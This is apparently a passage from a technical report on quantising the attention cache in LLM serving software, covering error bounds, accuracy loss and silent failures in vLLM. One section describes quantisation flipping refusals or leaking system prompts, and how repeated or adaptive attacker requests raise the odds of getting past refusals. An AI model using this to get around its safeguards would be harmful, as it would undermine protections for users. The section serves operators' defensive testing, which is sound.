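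In the serving system SGLang, calculating the bound added 11.9% to the attention program's running time with a 16-bit cache and only 0.35% with a quantised cache. But the quantised version already took about 5.5 times as long as the 16-bit one.

Wei and colleagues also describe an earlier formula that passed 32,256 checks and was still wrong. The checks had compared average errors with average bounds. In a counterexample with two tokens, the true TV was 0.050 and the formula gave 0.006.

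A bound on the error in one attention step does not determine whether the final answer is right. In Calver's tests with 8,000-token texts, the RULER score fell from 90.8% to 83.9% despite the checks, which Calver attributes to small value errors accumulating over layers and generated tokens. Storing the values in 16 bits reduced the loss to 0.4 points. Conversely, when Wei and colleagues aggressively quantised one layer at a time in a 28-layer model, the score did not fall for any layer.

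WitCert cannot cover eviction, because a deleted token has no reconstructed key to compare with the original. Kang and colleagues cite Xie's runtime bound for eviction, but the bound applies only if the software chooses tokens by random sampling. For the usual eviction policies, operators have to rely mainly on tests before deployment.

### Refusals, confidentiality and attackers

None of these guarantees, as published, covers refusals or confidentiality. A model can keep its score on long documents and still reveal its system prompt, and a small error in attention may change a reply that was close to a refusal. Zhang points out that quantisation can also remove refusals while perplexity hardly changes.

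Operators can adapt the test before deployment by counting each refusal flip or leaked prompt as a failure. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found at most one flip in 200 requests in their main test. By the same calculation, that result gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2.4%, if the classifier was right. They found 12 flips in 200 official HarmBench requests, or 6%, so the same policy would fail a 5% limit there.

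A policy that passes testing still offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If 5% of harmful requests cause a refusal flip, an attacker who sends 59 independent requests has a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Attackers can do better by adapting their requests to the replies, and calibration on ordinary traffic does not represent such requests. WitCert's general bound holds for any query, including an attacker's, but it limits only how far attention moves, not what the model writes.

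### Settings and silent failures in vLLM

Operators should also check which layers and tokens their serving software protects from quantisation by default. In vLLM 0.33, which Zhang tested in November 2026, the standard 8-bit and NVFP4 4-bit caches quantise every layer and do not keep sink tokens in 16 bits. UltraQuant, another 4-bit format, keeps four boundary layers in 16 bits by default, but vLLM 0.33 cannot run it with that default on Nvidia processors unless the operator modifies the software.

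The option `--kv-cache-dtype-skip-layers 0` keeps the first layer's cache in 16 bits, which fixed the 8-bit collapse of the Qwen2 models. But for some models, skipping layers crashes FlashAttention-3, the default attention software for 8-bit caches. As of 20 November, vLLM's developers had merged neither a proposed fix for the crash nor a proposed startup warning for models with a large key bias in the first layer.

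Operators need more than one kind of test. UltraQuant can also ignore cached text and give a wrong answer, without an error message, when vLLM processes a request that reuses that text together with a longer new prompt. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed prompts reveals the first-layer collapse but not this bug. To find it, operators have to send a follow-up request and a longer new prompt at the same time, and check that the follow-up answer still uses the earlier text.
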